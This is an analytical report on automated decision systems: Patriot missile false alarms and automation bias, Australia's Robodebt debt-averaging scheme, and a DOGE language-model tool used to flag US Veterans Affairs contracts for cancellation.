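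False tracks also appeared on other days. The AI Incident Database reproduces a television report that Patriot operators sometimes saw incoming missiles on their screens that did not exist. It also describes an American F-16 pilot who was warned that a radar had locked on to him, assumed the radar was Iraqi, and fired a missile at a Patriot battery.

### Why most alarms can be false

The US Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered these missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

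When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even a rare mistake about friendly flights can produce more alarms than the missiles do. This is an example of the base-rate problem. The real misclassification rate is not public, but suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and recognises all nine real missiles. It will then raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones. A crew that knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of a real missile at 9 in 50, or 18 per cent, even though the system classifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

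| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles (hypothetical) | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

False alarms outnumber true ones whenever the error rate is higher than about one in 4,600 flights. Crews could hardly have learned this from experience, because the theatre had about 60 Patriot fire units, so 50 alarms would average fewer than one per unit over the whole campaign.

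The table gives each flight one chance of being misread, but several units could see the same aircraft many times, and the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings in the millions. The error rate per sighting would therefore have to be far lower than the rates in the table. The table also leaves out false tracks caused by interference, like the one that led to White's death, because they don't depend on the number of flights in the same way that misreadings of real aircraft do.

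Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. This rough figure excludes any false alarms on which crews did not fire.

The same system would deserve much more trust in a war with many more enemy missiles. If an enemy fired 900 missiles and the number of false alarms stayed at 41, only about 4 per cent of alarms would be false, and a crew that stopped to question each one might be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board similarly called Patriot's largely automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

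### Friend or enemy, in ten seconds

Two shootdowns are too few to show how people generally behave with such systems. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

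After each answer, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. A control group received no advice and could not change their answers.

The likelihood that people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which the researchers scored from knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who did better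 in practice also switched less, from over 25 per cent of the time among those who got every practice round wrong to 18 per cent among those with a perfect score.

The differences are modest, and switching is the right choice when the advice is correct and the first answer was wrong. The fall at the top of the curve also depends on a small part of the sample, because most participants had low scores for AI background, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

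### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it, earning a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Civilians changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. A statistical model of only those rounds in which the AI was wrong estimated the chance of following its advice at 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

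The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgment even when they have reason to think the machine more reliable. Civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from accepting bad advice did not make them any less likely to reject good advice.

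That conclusion is doubtful because the count may include people whose first answer already matched correct advice, so they had nothing to change. The paper describes its analysis as covering advice that contradicted the first answer, but its totals suggest that it included all AI advice. If 702 people each did five easy rounds and AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, and the paper counts 516. The paper does acknowledge that its measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

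Algorithm aversion can still kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule telling crews always to doubt the machine would not have prevented this.

The comparison between cadets and civilians has other weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. They came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at one American academy. Cadets had also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians did little better than chance, so they had more reason to accept help. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for all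 the other ways in which people who attend West Point differ from civilians.

### What more training can do

Armies usually respond to automation bias by promising better training, and the West Point result gives them some encouragement. But it does not show that training caused the difference, because nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. A participant's AI background also did not predict mistakes once the model controlled for whether the person was a cadet. The cadets may have been more careful because of their military education, the selection that got them into the academy, or the knowledge that they might one day do such work for real.

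If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could even increase deference, by taking people from knowing nothing to knowing a little. But they compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

The content of training also matters. The RAF inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms, so more of the same training might have made them fire sooner.

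The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the survey described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Testing is a good reason to trust a system in most real settings, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but the cadets were responding to a reassuring label, and the Patriot crews had also been given plenty of reassurance.

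Neither experiment could reproduce the conditions in a Patriot control station. Survey participants would not die if they mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and they had no superior on the radio. The survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, whereas an Army general described air-defence duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The tests also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine raises no alarm.

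The advice in the survey was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The survey may therefore underestimate how much crews defer to a system that has nearly always been right. It also provides little evidence about officers who approve a long series of recommendations in the US military's Maven software or make the very short checks reported in Gaza.

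### What changed after 2003

The quickest change was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the rule reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but made the batteries less useful against the missiles they were there to stop. Luckily, no more missiles came, and the batteries did not launch again in that war. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

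British commanders concentrated on the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out recommendations to test every aircraft's IFF by challenge and response after take-off, and to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and a fix for the Mode 4 system, which had clearly performed poorly in many exercises before the war. It also called for new software, displays and training to give operators more control over the Patriot system.

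The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It now accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors taught crews how to question a classification. But the courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley doubts that even good training would be enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. In later tests of Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

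Inadequate preparation extends beyond Patriot and the Army. When the US Navy investigated how it had shot down one of its own jets, it found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

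## Robodebt: an automated debt scheme in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated process to reclaim money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. A computer spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight, and treated any shortfall in reported income as a probable debt. The process used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Australians call the scheme Robodebt, though Services Australia, which now pays benefits, lists four official names for its successive versions. The method was unlawful, and the government eventually cancelled or refunded the debts based on it.

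### An average treated as evidence

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office held an annual earnings figure, which shows how much a person earned over the year but not when.

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department combined the two sets of figures. The department divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in the year. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefit, the department inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, or did not reply, it demanded that they repay the benefit they would have lost had they earned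 the average.

Here is a simplified example with invented benefit rates. Someone earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, when they earn nothing. The maximum payment is $550 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $150 a fortnight (the "free area") before the payment is reduced, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents (the "taper"). For an income above $150, the payment is 550 − 0.5 × (income − 150), or zero if that is negative.

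| Simplified example | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in the payment | $0 | $425 |
| Payment due each fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Entitlement over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,625 |

The person reported everything truthfully and was correctly paid $7,150. Averaging cuts the calculated entitlement to $1,625, creating a false debt of $5,525. Each further fortnight on benefit would add $425, so the people with the most irregular work would get the largest false debts. Someone who earned the same $26,000 in six fortnights and claimed for the other 20 would face a demand for $8,500.

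Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that steady earnings were an unlikely assumption for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so a student who finishes a course in November and starts work in December has months of study and months of wages in the same tax year. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he had found it hard to believe at the time that the government had used it.

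### The work that officers stopped doing

Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with the tax office's, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer usually contacted the recipient and asked third parties for information. Witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that officers used averaging only when a thorough search had not found enough for an informed assessment.

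Officers carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The new scheme's planners expected 866,857 interventions and savings of about $1 billion. At the old pace, that many reviews would have taken about 43 years. By late 2016 the department was sending out about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of reviews its officers had previously done in a year.

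The department could work much faster because it had stopped looking for evidence and left that job to the recipients. They might need payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. The department could also record a debt against someone who didn't answer its letter because they had moved or were too ill.

Robodebt came close to what Bovens and Zouridis, writing about Dutch offices, called a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official decides routine cases. Its designers had decided in advance what the department should conclude when it did not know a person's fortnightly income. A compliance officer who saw that a recipient was a student could have asked when a summer job began. The automated process had no such step, and nobody at the department had to look at the case before the demand went out.

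### How the proposal reached Cabinet

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, a separate ministry responsible for welfare policy and law, obtained legal advice that using averaged income to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Human Services acknowledged in a briefing to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, that the law would probably have to change. Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the proposal further.

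The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, then misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet submission and added a statement that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income.

A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 proposals in the social services budget submission alone. In the weeks before a budget, the committee held meetings of four to six hours. Its members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals. They had full authority to reject the scheme, but lacked the time and information to find out what was wrong with it.

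Withnell's deception only partly explains the approval. Two of the Social Services officials he had misled realised before the committee met that the scheme used averaging. By then they had accepted Human Services' argument that this was no different in principle from officers' earlier use of averaging as a last resort, so no change in the law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that some of the scheme's developers honestly believed this. It also described the compliance branch that designed the scheme as profoundly ignorant of social security law, and criticised it for failing to involve the department's lawyers properly. A senior official had pressed her staff to meet an unrealistic timetable. The commission thought that with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without a change in the law, and might not have gone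 ahead at all.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Tenille Collins, an assistant director in that compliance branch, raised concerns in 2014 about putting the proposal forward untested, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Other staff told the inquiry they had felt silenced when they objected, and some left the public service.

When caseworkers made the assessments, they could correct a mistake in an individual file. Once a computer made them, staff who thought the rule was wrong had to persuade a manager to change it for everyone, and the promised savings depended on that rule. Similarly, in 2026, a staff warning did not reach the decision-makers before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing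 programmes and that managers have a set process for responding to their feedback.

Outside bodies had little more success. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry after heavy public criticism at the end of 2016. Social Services handed over its 2014 legal advice along with newer, more favourable advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the department also sent an explanation falsely suggesting that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

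In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, but he found problems with its fairness, transparency and usability (InnovationAus, *ServicesAus’ tech systems made robodebt worse*). The department had paused the scheme in January to fix some of its operational problems. It then resumed the scheme, and officials could now answer critics by pointing to the Ombudsman's conclusion.

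Recipients could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The department did not appeal these decisions. An appeal could have produced a more authoritative and public ruling on the method, whereas first-tier decisions in welfare cases were not published. The department could therefore lose one person's case and keep using the same calculation for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier decisions that reach significant conclusions of law and bringing important ones to senior officials' attention.

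The right of appeal, which Weber's model gives every citizen, helped the people who used it. But to use it, people had to recognise that the calculation was wrong, and they had little reason to suspect an error when the government wrote to them claiming to know their income. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### The courts and the cost

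In 2018 Renée Leon, who had become head of Human Services the year before, raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, did not give an opinion until September 2019, when he advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

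Later that month, four years after the scheme began, the Federal Court ruled on a challenge by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt. The government conceded the case without a contested hearing, and the court declared by consent that the government had not validly established the debt. Annual tax data alone could not show what she had earned in a particular fortnight.

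In 2020 the government promised to refund whatever it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It then settled a class action for $1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. InnovationAus reported that the compensation was $112 million for 400,000 people, an average of $280 each. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" and said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful.

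Evidence from the Royal Commission later led the claimants' lawyers to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. A year later it was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, the payments could have counted as income. The law would affect about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

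### Testing the government's case

The government's stated aim of recovering overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings was legitimate. Some recipients do report too little, by mistake or on purpose, and comparing their reports with tax records is a sensible way to choose which files an officer should check. Robodebt's designers went wrong by treating a mismatch as proof of a debt.

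The scheme also failed to save money. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023), and had to refund it. The two compensation payments come to $587 million, more than half the original savings target, excluding the cost of running the scheme and working out the refunds. The government had also weakened its ability to recover genuine overpayments. Some of the people it refunded may have owed something, but averaging could not show who or how much.

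Officials also argued in their defence that the department had always used averaging when it had nothing better. The Royal Commission rejected Morrison's evidence that he had been told of such a practice. Several witnesses confirmed to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the practice had existed, and Morrison welcomed this as support for his evidence in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). The old practice helps to explain why officials did not think they were doing anything new, but it does not make averaging lawful. The defence also overlooks the search for evidence that used to come first. An officer who had failed to get an answer from an employer at least knew that the evidence was missing, whereas under Robodebt the department had not asked employers.

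### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that the submission was apt to mislead Cabinet because it left out averaging and the legal objection to it. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison, Withnell, Wilson and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services when the scheme began. Holmes found that Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee.

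The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated inquiries would be oppressive for the individuals, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The official who oversees the commission then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A different decision-maker reopened the matter. The investigation began in April 2025 and included 35 days of private hearings.

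Its report, published in March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. Withnell and Wilson had both retired. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because their key admissions to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials had run the scheme, but said that even serious maladministration is often not corruption.

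The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission pointed out that he had read in February that averaging needed a change in the law, and in March had taken a proposal to Cabinet that mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that ministers have to rely on their departments, and that the head of Social Services had signed off the submission. It reasoned that if Morrison had asked what had changed, officials would probably have told him that they now understood how the scheme complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

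This is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it also shows that the minister's approval was a weak check. Morrison relied on the head of the department, who relied on officials, who had accepted the word of the branch that designed the scheme. The commission accepted that ministers are ultimately responsible for a faulty submission, even if they were not personally at fault.

A separate public service inquiry reported in September 2024 that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times. Leon's breaches included misrepresenting legal advice and delaying telling her minister about the legal problem. Both had already left the public service, so it could not demote or dismiss them. The Royal Commission had asked Parliament to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former department heads and formally declare that they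 had breached the code.

### Rules for later systems

Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek write in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted all of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review and the rules and algorithms would be published so that independent experts could check them. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. By February 2026 the government had changed its budget rules so that ministers must see any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation.

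The framework for automated decisions has taken longer, and the Attorney-General's department was still developing it in 2026 (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to assess the risks of an automated system and explain its decisions, and would generally forbid them to automate discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

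Another department had already taken discretion away from its assessors. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about older people who need care, and software has used it to set each person's funding level. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and were given less support, and the assessors could not override the result. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors overrule the software, but iTnews reported that the lower house had not yet passed it.

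## Language models and contract cuts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025

In March 2025 software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. It sent the opening pages of each contract to a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible answers), with a prompt asking whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that it could be cancelled. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported that it had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA says its own employees then decided which to cancel.

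The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it hires contractors for everything from computer support to landscaping. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government. He was working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut federal spending and Elon Musk led at the time.

### Thirty days to review every contract

In late February Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia started work at the VA on 17 March, when more than half of that time had passed. In *DOGE Days*, his diary of his time there, he calls the existing review method manual and tedious. Staff found the contract document, contacted the person responsible and worked out whether the VA needed the service.

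The department had 76,000 contracts by its own count and more than 90,000 by Lavingia's, and he told ProPublica that nobody could review so many by hand in the time available. But according to GAO, Congress's audit office, in November 2025 the VA had 2,658 contracting officers, the officials who award and manage contracts. If the number was similar in the spring, each officer would have had about 29 contracts to review in 30 days, by the department's count. They had other work, and some contracts would have taken days, but they could at least have started with the largest.

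Lavingia finished a first version of the program on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

### What the model read and what it looked for

The program ran each contract through the model twice. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the supplier, the total value and a description of the work, and wrote "Not found" for anything missing. In the second, it classified the contract as "munchable" or not and gave a reason.

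Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica equates this to about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it would be fewer than 2,000. The opening pages of these contracts contained only sparse summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models can accept more than 50 times as much text.

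The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes long extracts from the prompt, Lavingia's written instructions to the model. The prompt ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was consultants whose work employees could not take over. The model had to keep contracts at both levels and flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", as well as any service that employees could easily provide. The prompt also listed many examples, some of which conflicted.

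| Type of work | Keep | Flag for cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Maintenance of critical medical equipment | Healthcare technology management |
| Computing | Systems that directly support patient care | Data management, basic IT support |
| Medicines | Supply of medicines | Managing medicines over their lifecycle, analysing their prices |
| Oversight | Audits and compliance reviews | Backup administrative oversight |

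Healthcare technology management means looking after a hospital's medical equipment, so a contract to service a scanner could fit both columns. The prompt also included an instruction to flag support for the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded care and benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. The model could therefore recommend cutting work that helped the VA carry out that law.

The model flagged contracts for office internet access because they were several layers removed from care and staff could supposedly do the work. It flagged many audit contracts as "soft services", although the prompt had expressly exempted audits. Robodebt's computer applied a wrong formula as written, whereas a language model may fail to follow even a clear instruction, so nobody can tell from the prompt alone which contracts it will flag.

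Lavingia and other DOGE staff also revised the prompt in response to past errors, and ProPublica found that every such clarification dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

### Contracts worth $34 million

The model's output valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values total more than $37 billion, nearly half of the $78 billion that GAO says the VA committed to contracts in fiscal year 2025.

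Sometimes the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model picked up an unrelated number from the page. Lavingia did not need a language model for this step, because the correct values were in USASpending, a public database. He acknowledged the errors but said VA staff later corrected them.

### The ceiling lifts

One flagged contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. The lifts are overhead hoists that staff use to reposition patients. According to the contract, they are critical safety devices for employees and patients and must be properly maintained and inspected.

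The model returned "Not found" in every field on its first pass. On the second, it found no evidence of essential medical procedures, treated the work as administrative by default, and labelled the contract "munchable". An employee who found nothing useful in the opening pages could have read on or telephoned the hospital. The published extracts allow the answer "N/A" for a contract modification, but include no option for a contract whose purpose is unclear. Missing information counted against the contract, much as it had against benefit recipients under Robodebt.

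Reading the whole contract would have helped, but the model would still have had to choose between the instruction to keep maintenance of critical equipment and the instruction to cut healthcare technology management. A nurse would know how often a ward uses its lifts and what happens when one breaks. An equipment manager would know whether the hospital's own technicians could inspect them, and a contracting officer would know how long finding another supplier would take. The prompt contained none of this information, and much of it would not be in the contract either.

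The prompt also rested on the assumption that the VA could easily bring many services in-house. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on that ground, while the department had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that the freeze kept the VA from hiring people to take over the work.

### What the employees reviewed

Lavingia says that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and that the department cancelled nothing without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, told ProPublica that the decisions followed careful reviews by senior leaders, contracting officials and the employees responsible for the contracts. He also said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

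It is not publicly known how long these employees had to review the tool's list. The reports of very short deadlines are about an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived. On 21 February, officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions, a term that also covers orders under a larger contract, in less than 11 hours. That is about 95 an hour across the department, and some offices did not finish. Four days later, DOGE representatives and senior VA advisers ordered terminations although some reviews were incomplete. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports these findings by the VA's inspector general.

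In the same period, an internal email required staff to justify keeping a contract in one sentence of no more than 255 characters. One employee recalled having a few hours to respond. In *Letter to VA Secretary Collins Regarding Contract Cancellations*, several members of Congress, including McGarvey and Morrison (2025), asked why employees had to reply within an hour.

The department first planned to cancel more than 870 contracts, but announced on 3 March that it would cancel 585. According to Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*, the department said the responsible experts could stop a cancellation if they thought it would harm veterans' services. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King instead said, in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), that VA leaders paused some cancellations after the list leaked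 and people saw what the contracts were for.

The tool cannot have caused the cancellations announced on 3 March, because Lavingia had not yet written it. By June, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled. They included contracts to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and to measure and improve nursing care. Two dozen is about 1 per cent of the flagged contracts. Reviewers may have rejected most of the recommendations or not yet reached them. The VA could also have cancelled some of the two dozen for reasons unrelated to the tool. The department has not released the reviewers' decisions on each flagged contract, their reasons or the time they took, which would help to settle these questions.

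### Who had the discretion

Under the old method, a reviewer asked the person responsible for a contract what it was for before judging whether the VA needed it. Lavingia used a language model to make the first judgment, so contracting officers and clinicians could contribute only after a contract was on a list for possible cancellation. The designers of the Dutch student grants system had also taken over decisions from caseworkers, but they were translating a detailed law. Lavingia, who had joined the VA the day before, had to decide in his prompt what counted as necessary to its health service.

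Kasperowicz may be right that people made every final decision. Whether they had meaningful control depends on how much time they had and whether they could reject DOGE's suggestions. Lavingia writes that DOGE "had no direct authority" and that agency heads let it take the blame for unpopular decisions, but the inspector general reports that DOGE representatives joined in directing officials to terminate contracts in February. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decisions.

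Lavingia published a version of his code with Musk's approval. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended a similar practice, in which agencies publish their decision rules. Outside experts could then examine the prompt, and contractors wrote to Lavingia to ask how to keep their contracts. DOGE dismissed him in May after he gave a press interview about his work. The department has declined to say whether it will keep using the tool.

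In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the ProPublica reporter Brandon Roberts objects to using a computer to solve what he calls a political and social problem. Deciding what a health service can do without is partly a political choice, and an elected government is entitled to make it. But Lavingia's prompt left much of that choice to a model without specifying which contracts the law required.

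### What the auditors found

Blumenthal and King asked the inspector general in June 2025 to investigate the cancellations, including the use of AI. The inspector general reported in September 2026 on 2,210 contract actions. The VA had terminated 535 of them and later reinstated 100 of those, nearly one in five. It had never terminated the other 1,675.

One of the reinstated contracts paid for audits of invoices from companies that examine veterans claiming disability benefits. VA officials cut this useful contract on 25 February, before Lavingia's model began flagging others like it, and restored it about six months later.

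The department had told Congress in May 2025 that it had terminated 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion. The inspector general put the value of the 435 terminations at about $1.1 billion. One contract that the VA had listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*, from the House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats, had already pointed out that the previous administration had ended at least 80 of the contracts on the list. VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who did not know contracting terms. The reported findings do not connect these errors to Lavingia's tool, but the errors make it harder to rely on his assurance that VA staff corrected the tool's figures.

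Other findings favoured the department. The inspector general said contracting officials had generally followed procurement rules, and made no recommendations. About 86 per cent of the terminated actions involved consulting. Democratic Senate staff had earlier concluded that most of about 650 cancelled contracts appeared to provide direct services to veterans or support critical operations. Both counts could be accurate, because they cover different sets of contracts and a consultant may also be doing critical work.

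The VA said the report confirmed that it had saved more than $1 billion without harming care. But the $1.1 billion figure is the full value of the contracts, including money the VA had already paid. And Benjamin Ambrose, who had fixed errors between VA computer systems under a cancelled contract, told lawmakers in 2025 that nobody was left to do the work and that some veterans could not get their benefits.

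The findings that Military Times reported do not answer the senators' questions about AI. GAO also had trouble getting answers when it reviewed DOGE's savings claims across government, because DOGE did not respond to its requests for meetings or documents. Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026) describes a military health contract on which DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings, although nobody had terminated or reduced it. DOGE said it calculated savings by subtracting the amount already committed from a contract's total value. By that method, a fully committed $35,000 contract would show no savings, but it would show almost $34 million if someone entered its value as $34 million.

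### The White House rules on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on AI in civil agencies in April 2025, a few weeks after Lavingia wrote his tool. It counts a use of AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight, with clear accountability and the ability to intervene.

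For the contract tool, much depends on the words "principal basis". Cancelling a maintenance contract can affect patients' safety, but if a department says its employees reviewed every contract afresh, it can argue that the AI's list was not a principal basis for the decision. An outsider would need the review records to test that argument.

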